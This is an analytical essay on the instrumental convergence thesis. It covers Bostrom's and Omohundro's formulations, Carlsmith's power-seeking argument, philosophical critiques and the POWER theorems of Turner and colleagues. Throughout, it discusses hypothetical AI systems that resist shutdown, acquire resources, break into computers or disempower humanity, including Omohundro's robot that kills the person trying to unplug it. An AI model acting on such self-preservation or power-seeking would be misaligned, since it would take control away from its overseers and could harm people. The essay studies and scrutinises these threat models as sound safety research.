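# The instrumental convergence thesis: its formulations, and what a measure-based version would need to establish

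## The thesis and the argument about AI risk that rests on it

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same few means, above all survival, resources and power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued for much the same idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The thesis has since become a main premise of the argument that advanced AI could permanently take power away from humanity.

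The thesis depends on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. Suppose a woman catches a train to visit her sister. Seeing her sister is a final goal, because she wants it for its own sake. Catching the train is an instrumental goal, because she wants it only as a way to get there. Other passengers may share that instrumental goal but have different final goals, such as getting a job or watching a football match. Similarly, suppose a robot's only final goal is to win games of chess. Staying switched on is not part of that goal, but the robot can't win without power, so staying on becomes an instrumental goal. The same would be true of a robot whose only final goal was to fold laundry.

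### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's five values

The chess robot is Omohundro's own example. He expected advanced AI systems to have "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his March 2008 presentation in Memphis, gives the argument in brief. It starts from any system that picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system is built. Such a system may be able to change its own software. A better algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, and a mistake that altered its goal would do damage for just as long, so the system has reason to study itself and make its goal explicit before it changes anything.

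Omohundro then turns to economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by its own preferences. He appeals to the expected utility theorem, under which an agent that nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it had a utility function and always chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The other drives follow from this. The system would guard its utility function, since a future version with a different one would work for something else. It would also protect itself, and it would acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

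Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, predicted that the chess robot would break into computers, rob banks, and kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it. The last prediction assumes that staying on is useful to the robot and that its utility function counts only chess games, so that murder carries no negative weight. Omohundro acknowledges the second assumption. As a remedy, he proposed adding prosocial terms to the utility function and building laws and enforcement around such machines.

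Omohundro (2016) also conceded, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, that the drives do not apply to "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but he set these aside as irrelevant to most real systems. He may well be right, but this is a claim about which goals real systems will have, and nothing in the logic of the drives supports it.

Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. He also answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would grasp moral truths and change its goals as a result. If David Hume was right, beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If Hume was wrong, an agent might still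 have desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might reason superbly about means but lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which combinations are logically possible, and leaves open which ones engineers will produce and how easily.

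Claims about means are attractive because orthogonality makes a machine's behaviour hard to predict. If the thesis is true, knowing only that a machine is vastly intelligent does not tell us whether it values human welfare or the decimals of pi. Bostrom sees three ways to predict its behaviour anyway. The designers may have succeeded in giving it a goal they chose. A digital mind copied from a human brain may inherit that person's motives. Or we can reason about the means that almost any goal would call for, which requires no knowledge of the final goal. This last method should work better as agents get smarter, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

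Bostrom argues that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of getting what it ultimately wants across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. Later critics have questioned this step from what is useful to what agents will do. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, which people don't feel toward filing a tax return, for example, even though filing one is a sensible means to most of what they want.

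Bostrom lists five such values, which he kept in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The first is self-preservation, because an agent with goals for the future can usually do more to achieve them if it continues to exist. The second is goal-content integrity, which means preserving one's present final goals, because an agent that still has those goals tomorrow will still be working for them. Bostrom thinks this is more basic than survival for software agents, which can copy themselves and switch bodies, though he notes cases where an agent would rewrite its own goals, for instance to make a promise credible. The third is cognitive enhancement, which improves decisions, and the fourth is better technology, which turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values. Each of these has drawbacks, and Bostrom qualifies his claims about them. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little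 use for more intelligence of its own, and one that never bets loses little by having incoherent beliefs. He therefore sees less pressure towards perfect rationality than Omohundro does.

Resource acquisition is the fifth value, and Bostrom makes his strongest claims about it. He argues that a superintelligence with no competitive society around it would not necessarily stop at a modest level of resources, even though much of what people acquire beyond their survival needs goes on status, friends and influence. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, and launching a single self-replicating probe could begin the settlement of much of the observable universe. Even a modest goal might not set a limit. An expected-utility maximiser that has to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use further resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that each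 meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has higher expected utility. The example therefore assumes, as Bostrom states, that the agent gives up nothing it cares about by using the extra resources. He adds that agents with powerful competitors, or without an easy way to expand, may not find expansion worthwhile.

### The argument from power-seeking

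Later authors grouped these values under the word "power". Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, uses the word for roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent with many kinds of objective in a given environment. Carlsmith treats each of Bostrom's five values as something that adds to an agent's power. As he remarks, this definition makes power useful almost by definition. It leaves open whether particular things, such as money, computing hardware or influence over people, would be power in this sense for the AI systems that people build, and whether those systems would seek them.

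Carlsmith illustrates this with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team got a reward for touching the blocks and ramps around them, but both learned to move them and so use them as resources. The hiders even learned to lock ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith grants that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

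Most failures of AI systems do not involve power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. He calls this behaviour misaligned because the designers did not intend it and it comes from the system's objectives rather than from incompetence. People might suffer badly, but they could notice the fault and fix it. The same system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid. According to Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence, if a capable planning system pursues flawed objectives in some circumstances, then by default one should expect it to seek power in unintended ways in some circumstances too.

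He builds this into an argument with six premises. The labels come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) by David Thorstad, a philosopher who disputes the argument.

1. Possibility: by 2070 developers will be able, at a price they can afford, to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand what power over people and their surroundings would achieve.
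2. Incentives: developers and users will have strong reasons to build such systems and put them to work.
3. Alignment difficulty: a system that never seeks power against its designers' intentions will be much harder to make than one that sometimes would, but still looks attractive enough to use.
4. Power-seeking: some systems in use will meet situations in which they do seek power in this way, with very large effects. Carlsmith suggests damage of more than a trillion dollars as a yardstick.
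5. Disempowerment: the power-seeking will grow, over all such systems together, until nearly everyone has lost power for good.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith assesses each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. In 2021 he put the probability that all the premises hold at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, and Thorstad takes his wording from that 2025 version. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review similar reasoning under the name "the Problem of Power-Seeking".

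The third and fourth premises both rely on instrumental convergence. The connection to the fourth is clear, because if power helps with most objectives, a system with the wrong objective will probably have a use for it. The connection to the third is less obvious. In Thorstad's reconstruction, alignment is difficult because it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve. If such goals were common, developers could make many mistakes about a system's objectives and still end up with something harmless, like the faulty grid. Without the thesis, the argument would need some other reason to expect misaligned systems to seek power, and Carlsmith regards something like instrumental convergence as the strongest reason.

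He acknowledges that his hypothesis is empirical and could fail. He can imagine a grid system that plans cleverly for the wrong objective but never considers plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training has steered it away from them. He suspects that this would be hard to arrange, because the system would have to repeatedly overlook a fact that is plain from its own model of the world. He answers the objection that most people are not especially eager for power by saying that circumstances explain much of their restraint. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This reply is only partly satisfactory, because crossing a street harms nobody, and the argument needs systems that would seek power even when doing so would terribly harm others.

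### Utility, expected utility and the meaning of "most goals"

Carlsmith tries to avoid models of utility maximisation, but attempts to prove versions of the thesis rely on them. A small example can introduce these models. Suppose a machine can end the day in one of three ways: switched off, playing chess, or playing Go. Two agents, A and B, value these outcomes differently.

| Outcome | Utility for A | Utility for B |
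|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 6 |
| Chess | 10 | 0 |
| Go | 4 | 10 |

Each column is a utility function. Now suppose the machine can shut down or stay on, and that if it stays on, its owner will pick chess with probability 0.7 and Go with probability 0.3. Under A, the expected utility of staying on is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, against 0 for shutdown, so the machine stays on. Under B, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, against 6 for shutdown, so the machine shuts down, even though it can reach its favourite outcome only by staying on. If the machine could pick the game itself, it would stay on under either function, because it would then get the outcome with utility 10.

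In that last arrangement, leaving ties aside, an agent can rank the three outcomes in six ways, and only the two rankings with Off at the top favour shutdown. If every ranking has the same weight, two thirds of goals favour staying on. But if developers prefer machines that shut down willingly, those two rankings might each turn up 30% of the time and the other four 10% each. Then 60% of goals would favour shutdown. The outcomes and the choice are the same in both cases, so what most goals favour depends on how the goals are weighted.

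We cannot find out what most full utility functions favour by counting them, because there are infinitely many ways to assign numbers to three outcomes. Infinitely many of these put Off at the top, and infinitely many do not. We can pair off the members of the two groups with none left over. We can do the same with the points on a one-centimetre line and a two-centimetre line, but we call the second line longer because we compare lengths instead of counting points. Length is a measure, which is a rule that gives sets a size. A probability distribution is a measure with a total size of 1. The statement that most goals favour staying on is neither true nor false until someone specifies a measure over goals.

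Bostrom's definition uses the more cautious phrase "a wide range" of final goals, which could be read without any measure. But a wide range of goals can still be improbable as a group, and the thesis is supposed to let people predict the behaviour of a machine whose goals they do not know. To do that, they need to know how probable the various goals are. Equal weights over every conceivable goal would describe possible agents, whereas Carlsmith's third and fourth premises are about the systems that developers will actually build. The weights relevant to those premises therefore depend on how such systems come to have their goals.

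## What the verbal statements leave open

Bostrom's statement of the thesis has other gaps besides the missing measure. According to Bostrom, certain means would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". This sentence infers what agents are likely to do from what would help them. Just before it, Bostrom makes the stronger claim that there are goals "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue, but he does not explain how to get from "many" to "almost any".

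### Usefulness, pursuit and catastrophic pursuit

The usefulness claim is that certain means would help to achieve a wide range of final goals. Thorstad calls this Goal Realization, and the philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, calls it the convergent instrumental value thesis. The pursuit claim, which Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would in fact pursue those means. Gallow's instrumental convergence thesis is close to this second claim, but it concerns what it would be rational for a superintelligent agent to pursue, so it predicts behaviour only if the agent is rational.

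Gallow uses himself as a counterexample to the inference that an agent is likely to pursue whatever would help it achieve its ends. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he assigns a utility of 6 to his present life and 10 to life as a billionaire. Trying lowers his utility by 2 whether or not he succeeds, and he has a 1% chance of success. The expected utility of trying is then 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 6 − 2 = 4.04, which is less than the 6 he gets by not trying.

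Bostrom says that an agent must weigh the benefits of better technology against the difficulty of obtaining it and learning to use it, and that an agent may prefer to be less intelligent if intelligence takes a lot of resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. These qualifications are sensible, but they mean that the word "implying" is too strong.

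Some people have suggested to Gallow that the costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. Given the orthogonality thesis, we can't know a priori what such an agent would mind giving up. But this doesn't fully answer the suggestion, because a more capable agent will also fail less often at what it attempts, and its rate of failure does not depend on what it wants.

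The word "incentivised" can hide the same inference. As Gallow points out, it may mean either that having something would be useful to an agent or that pursuing it would be rational, and people sometimes argue for usefulness and then draw conclusions about behaviour. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) quotes Carlsmith as expecting agents with problematic objectives to have incentives, "other things equal", to gain and keep power. Other things are not equal when gaining power takes substantial resources, is risky, or requires the agent to give up something else it values.

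Thorstad's example is that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A defender of Bostrom could answer that "the agent's goal" means everything the agent values, weighed together. On that reading, robbing the bank would not serve Thorstad's goal, so the example would no longer show that an agent may decline to pursue something useful to its goal. But the usefulness claim would then be much harder to establish, because one would have to show that the benefits of power outweigh whatever the agent dislikes about getting it.

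Even if the pursuit claim is true, it does not specify how much power agents would seek. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive a salary every month, but far fewer people pursue it by robbing banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people find ruling the world unappealing, not just because they expect to fail. The argument for existential risk therefore requires what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue means such as money and power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

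Carlsmith also treats seeking power and disempowering humanity as separate premises, his fourth and fifth. But he adds up the power-seeking of all the systems in use, so his argument may not need any single agent to seek power on this scale.

### How recent authors state the thesis

Thorstad collects three recent statements of the thesis, all of them versions of the usefulness claim. Bales and colleagues (2024) take the thesis to be that gaining resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Leonard Dung (2024) takes it to be that some goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, in a forthcoming paper, say that survival, resources and technology are useful for almost any final goal.

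Defining the thesis in this way is fine if a separate argument connects usefulness to behaviour. Dung (2024) makes the connection in one sentence of the abstract to *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*: misaligned AI "will try to disempower humanity", because doing so would serve a large range of misaligned goals. An abstract has to be brief, but this sentence goes straight from usefulness to catastrophic pursuit. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, is a milder case. One of its headings is about why capable systems develop goals of self-preservation, which concerns pursuit, but the text below it relies on the usefulness half of Bostrom's sentence and adds only that systems "might" develop such goals.

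Other authors make claims about behaviour from the start. Carlsmith makes a pursuit claim, that we should expect capable planners with flawed objectives to seek power by default. Tarsney's informal version is also a pursuit claim, because it defines a convergent instrumental goal as something that most final goals make it rational to pursue.

### Which goals, which situations, and what power

If "a wide range" of goals just means a very large number of them, the thesis predicts nothing, as the example of the machine that can shut down showed. Gallow proves more generally that whenever two options in a one-off decision differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each option. In a forum discussion, he asked anyone who objected to his way of spreading probabilities over desires to say which distribution they would use instead, which seems a fair request.

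The phrase "a wide range of situations" is at least as vague. Gallow thinks he knows a natural way to spread probabilities over desires, but he knows of none for the decisions an agent might face. Which decision the agent faces matters a great deal. An agent might want only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, in which case hoarding resources or improving its own mind would just delay the delivery. Another agent might want only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing that button changes its goal to pressing the right-hand button as often as possible, and pressing the right-hand button changes the goal back. This agent serves its present goal best by letting its goals change, although Bostrom lists goal preservation among the convergent values.

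Bostrom makes an exception for agents with powerful rivals. He acknowledges that strategic considerations also complicate matters for an agent that is unsure whether other superintelligences exist, and that an agent that suspects it is in a simulation may have quite different instrumental reasons.

The verbal statements are also ambiguous about how goals and situations combine. Suppose there are ten situations, and every goal favours gathering resources in nine of them and no goal does in the tenth. Gathering resources is then the better choice in 90% of all pairs of a goal and a situation. But if the machines that people build will mostly face the tenth situation, we can't use the 90% figure to predict what they will do. We would need to know what most goals favour in the situations that will actually arise.

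"Power" raises a different problem, because one can define it so that its usefulness is a tautology. Gallow considers defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs. Power in this sense is useful to everyone, but so are cost-free birthday candles, and that is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to have them. The definition also depends on the agent's ends. If we do not know what a machine wants, we do not know what power would be for it, or whether it could have more power without people having less.

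Some authors define power as having more options, which avoids the tautology, but then it is no longer obvious that power is always useful. Gallow notes that more options take longer to consider, and that other people may resent someone who has more options than they do. Tarsney defends a definition of roughly this kind, based on the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He answers the tautology objection by pointing out that this range does not depend on the agent's particular ends. He admits that his simplest results are elementary, but they imply that an agent may be willing to give something up or run a risk for more power, which does not follow from a tautology. The results still leave open how often real choices can be ranked by power in this sense, and whether agents that gain it would take anything away from humans.

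### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the words "increase the chances" need closer examination. He starts from the widely accepted view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry in the rain has a reason to open an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. On this view, Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. Whether this premise is true depends on what promotion is, and philosophers have given two main kinds of account.

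On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more probable than some baseline, but the baseline is hard to specify. If it is the probability of success when the agent does nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, although it is sometimes the best way to get a job. The probability of success when the agent does not perform the action also fails as a baseline. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who is certain to get a post if he writes to either the department chair or the dean. If Artie would write to the dean whenever he did not write to the chair, then writing to the chair does not raise his chances, so it would not count as promoting his goal, even though it guarantees him the job.

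The remaining proposal compares the goal's probability just before and just after the action. Artie, now employed, wants tenure. He will publish regularly with probability 0.88, sporadically with probability 0.1, and not at all with probability 0.02. His chances of tenure in these cases are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.001. Before he decides, his overall chance is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.911. If he then publishes sporadically, his chance drops to 0.75, so sporadic publication would count as working against his goal, which is absurd because publishing nothing would leave him with almost no chance.

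Sharadin's solution is to make promotion contrastive. An action promotes a goal only relative to an alternative action, and it does so when the goal is more probable given the action than given the alternative. Sporadic publication promotes tenure compared with no publication, but not compared with regular publication.

Bostrom's premise must then specify an alternative too. Compared with acquiring no resources at all, acquiring extreme levels of resources plausibly promotes almost any goal. But a reason of this kind is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between those two options, and Sharadin remarks that people could prevent such choices by guaranteeing every agent, artificial or human, a basic income. He compares the agent to an imaginary man, Brett, who has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. Brett's reason is alarming only if he will often face that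 choice.

If the premise compares acquiring vast resources with acquiring moderate ones, it would be frightening, but Sharadin thinks it is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now can do so as easily with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would do worse with the million.

Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips is a partial answer, because each check makes success slightly more probable. So extreme resources can promote even an easy goal if the agent has time to use them, but the gum buyer doesn't have that time. Sharadin also considers open-ended goals, such as calculating the decimals of pi, for which more resources always seem better. He replies that nobody has shown that such goals make up a large proportion of all goals. Even when having extreme resources is better than having moderate ones, pursuing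 them may not be, because the pursuit is harder and can fail in worse ways. Gallow makes the same point about the billionaire.

On fit-based accounts of promotion, an action promotes a goal if it improves the fit between the goal and the world, meaning that it brings the world closer to what the goal represents. If an agent wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, each grain it counts improves the fit. These accounts do not rely on probability, so an agent can promote a goal that nobody can achieve, such as the goal of achieving nothing, whose probability is always zero. Sharadin argues that acquiring resources does not improve the fit unless the goal itself involves having them. For example, a millionaire who wants to buy gum does not improve the fit by gaining another dollar.

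But fit alone seems too narrow an account of means. When a woman buys a train ticket to visit her sister, the purchase does not in itself make the world more like one in which they are together, but it is clearly a means to seeing her. Sharadin notes that defenders of fit usually allow that raising a goal's probability can also promote it. This brings back the question of which alternative the increase is measured against.

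Sharadin concludes that neither account supports Bostrom's premise, and that arguments about instrumental convergence are no reason to be scared. There appears to be no direct published reply. *On Promoting the Dead Certain* (2017) defends a probabilistic account against an earlier argument by Behrends, DiPaolo and Sharadin about desires that are certain to be satisfied, but it came out years before Sharadin applied these ideas to Bostrom. Sharadin also mentions Luke Elson's alternative to contrastive promotion as a solution to the baseline problem, but thinks it would be no more favorable to Bostrom.

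His argument shows that a statement of the thesis has to name the agent's alternatives. Anyone who models agents as expected-utility maximisers can easily accept this, because such agents choose by comparing their options. His reassuring conclusion is less secure. He refutes a claim about almost all goals, but if even a third of machines' possible goals favoured extreme resources over moderate ones, we would still have plenty to worry about. We would therefore need to know the actual share.

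### A template for a precise version

A precise version of the thesis would have the following form: under measure M, at least a share 1 − d of goals make an agent in any situation of class E choose an action in set D. In symbols, for every situation e in E,

M({u in U : C(u, e) is in D}) ≥ 1 − d

Here U is the space of goals, u is one goal, and C(u, e) is the action that an agent with goal u chooses in situation e. The measure M has total size 1. Anyone who asserts the thesis has to specify seven things.

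- The space of goals, U. It might contain every utility function over a list of outcomes, or only misaligned goals. It should include scruples like Thorstad's if agents can have them.
- The measure, M, which gives each set of goals its weight.
- The class of situations, E. This includes the options open to the agent, what each would cost, and how likely each is to succeed.
- The choice rule, C. Most formal work assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Tarsney adopts the assumption too, though he is sceptical of the usual argument that sufficiently optimised agents must behave this way.
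- The set of actions, D, such as staying switched on, gaining some resources, or taking control of everything.
- The size of d, which says how many exceptions the thesis allows.
- The link from M to real systems, meaning a reason to think that the goals of the machines people build resemble a draw from M.

For the machine that can be off, play chess or play Go, let U be the six rankings of these outcomes, let M weight them equally, and let E contain only the situation in which the machine picks the game itself. If it always chooses its favourite outcome, two thirds of goals make it stay on, so the template holds with d = 1/3. If M instead uses the weights for developers who prefer willing shutdown, only 40% of goals do, so d must be at least 0.6. If the owner picks the game at random, rankings are no longer enough. A machine that ranks Go first, off second and chess last might choose to stay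 on or be off, depending on how much better it thinks Go is, so U must contain full utility functions.

The template also shows why pursuit does not imply catastrophic pursuit. The actions that would disempower humanity are a small part of the actions that gain some power. Even if 99% of goals lead an agent to choose an action in the larger set, there may be none that leads it to choose one in the smaller set. The usefulness claim is not about choices, so it does not fit the template until someone adds a choice rule.

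How small d has to be depends on what one wants to show. Gallow is willing to call an act convergent if an agent with random desires would choose it from a menu of n acts with a probability above 1/n. With ten acts, 11% would be enough, so d could be 0.89. "Almost any" suggests a d close to zero, but a large d might be enough for an argument about risk. If each of 100 systems had an independent 1% chance of having a goal that led it to seize control, the chance that at least one would have such a goal would be about 63%. Copies of one model would not be independent, so the number of different systems also matters.

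The verbal versions fill in rather little of this.

| Version | What the statement supplies | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Almost any final goal; five kinds of means; agents that are good at reasoning about means | The measure, the situations, how far agents go (the set D), d, the link |
| Bales and colleagues | Three kinds of useful subgoal | The measure, the situations, the choice rule, the set D, d, the link |
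| Ngo and Bales | Three kinds of useful means; "almost any" goal, which suggests a small d | The measure, the situations, the choice rule, the set D, the link |
| Dung, in his abstract | Misaligned goals; disempowering humanity as the action | The measure, the situations, the choice rule, d, a link from "a large range" of misaligned goals to the likely ones |
| Carlsmith | Capable planners with flawed objectives; unintended power-seeking | The measure, the circumstances, an exact choice rule, d, the link |
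| *Institutional AI* | Bostrom's five kinds of means | The same as for Bostrom |

Tarsney gives a fuller version. His goals are utility functions over a finite list of at least three outcomes, and he allows any probability distribution over them that treats the outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible goals, and gives no weight to complete indifference. In each situation, the agent chooses between two positions, one of which gives it more power. It maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. One of his definitions of convergence requires the agent to be strictly more likely to choose the position with more power, and a more demanding one requires it to do so with probability 1.

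To connect the argument to real systems, he relies on the orthogonality thesis and on the premise that developers cannot be very confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have trained a default tendency out of it. He leaves open how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because he is unsure whether such tendencies will be hard to remove.

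## Counting reward functions: the theorems of Turner and colleagues

The best-known attempt to replace Bostrom's "wide range" of goals with a definite count is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Turner and colleagues ask what an agent would do if it always acted optimally for its goal, and how the answer changes when only the goal changes. According to Thorstad, most later power-seeking theorems build on their model.

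### The model

Turner and colleagues model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, and the agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function, which represents the agent's final goal, assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number for each step it spends there.

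The machine that can be off, play chess or play Go fits this model if we let it act repeatedly. It begins in a state called Start. If it shuts down, it moves to Off and never leaves. If it stays on, it moves to Chess. From then on, it can keep playing the same game or switch between Chess and Go, but it can never return to Start.

A policy is a rule that selects one action for each state. To compare policies, we need the discount rate γ (gamma), which measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. With γ = 0.99, it counts about 98% as much, so an agent with a discount rate near 1 is far-sighted.

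A policy's discounted visit distribution gives its total discounted visits to each state. The machine has four such distributions to choose from, listed here for γ = 0.5.

| Policy | Start | Off | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Play chess for ever | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch to Go and stay there | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternate between the games | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

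The value of a policy is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. Suppose Start has a reward of 0, Off 0.7, Chess 0.3 and Go 0.9. With γ = 0.5, shutting down has a value of 0.7, and switching to Go has a value of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. No other policy has a higher value than shutting down, so shutting down is optimal. With γ = 0.9, shutting down has a value of 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 and switching to Go has a value of 0.9 × 0.3 + 8.1 × 0.9 = 7.56, so the optimal policy for the same reward function is now to stay on. The optimal value of a state, V*, is the value of the best policy from that state.

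Alternating between the games is never the only best policy, because the machine would do at least as well by settling on whichever game has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call the visit distribution that alternating produces "dominated", and they can leave it out of their theorems.

### POWER as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues adopt a philosophical account on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent can achieve one goal from there, so they average it over a probability distribution of reward functions. The plain average has two faults. It usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and it credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, over which it has no control. They therefore define a corrected quantity, which they write in capitals:

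POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward of state s, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state. The remaining steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step on, with nearer steps counting for more. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

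Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. From Off, the machine can only remain in Off, so the POWER of Off is the average of one such number, 1/2. From Chess, it can choose the game with the higher reward and receive that reward from the next step onwards, so the POWER of Chess is the average of the higher of two such numbers, 2/3. In general, the highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), because all n lie below x with probability x^n, and the average is the area under the curve 1 − x^n between 0 and 1.

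POWER depends on how often an agent can visit states, as well as how many it can reach. If the rules forced the machine back to chess after every round of Go, it could play Go only every other step. The POWER of Chess would then be (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent but falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues include a room of this kind in their example. They prefer POWER to an older measure, empowerment, which in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of different states an agent could be in after exactly n steps. The choice of n is arbitrary, and they describe a case in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether n is odd or even.

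However, a state's POWER depends partly on the distribution of reward functions. If we were certain that the machine's reward function gave 1 to Off and 0 to every other state, Off would have the highest possible POWER.

Under the paper's definition, one action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. An action can meet this definition whether or not the agent wants power.

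The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say you have the power to win the lottery. For agents with limited knowledge, Turner and colleagues define a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually come up with. Their example is an environment with five final states, two of which are nearly impossible to find because only one action out of an astronomical number leads to each. If rewards are uniform and the agent is far-sighted, its POWER in this sense is 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 when it knows how to reach three of the final states, and 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five. Their theorems about POWER use the original definition.

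### How many reward functions favour staying on

With the same random rewards, Off, Chess and Go are equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal for a far-sighted machine under two thirds of reward functions, the same fraction as for the equally weighted rankings. If staying on let the machine reach k states in which it could remain, staying on would be optimal for k/(k + 1) of reward functions, which is 90% when k is 9 and 99% when k is 99. The number k depends on how finely the modeller divides up what the machine might do, and Thorstad has objected that the result reverses if the modeller divides up the shutdown state instead.

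A machine that cares only about the next step compares Off with Chess, and each has the higher reward under half of the reward functions. For discount rates γ between 0 and 1, the proportion of reward functions that favour staying on is 1/2 + γ/6. Let C and G be the rewards of Chess and Go. After rescaling, staying on is worth either C or (1 − γ)C + γG, whichever is higher. The second is higher only when G exceeds C, and the average gain is γ/6, so staying on is worth 1/2 + γ/6 on average. Because the reward of Off is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls below what staying on is worth equals that average. This proportion rises with γ, so the machine's further options matter more when it cares more about the future.

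The POWER of Chess and the proportion of reward functions for which a far-sighted machine stays on both happen to be 2/3. If each state's reward is the higher of two uniform random numbers instead of a single one, the POWER of Off rises to 2/3 and that of Chess to 4/5. Staying on is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because whether it is optimal depends only on which state has the highest reward.

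### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Drawing every state's reward independently from the same distribution is a strong assumption about goals. Turner and colleagues avoid it by comparing each reward function only with its own rearrangements. A reward function's orbit is the set of reward functions we get by shuffling its values among the states in every possible way. Take the reward function that gives 10 to Off, 5 to Chess and 0 to Go. If we leave out Start, whose reward doesn't affect the choice, the orbit has six members, one for each ranking of the three outcomes. A far-sighted machine stays on under four of them.

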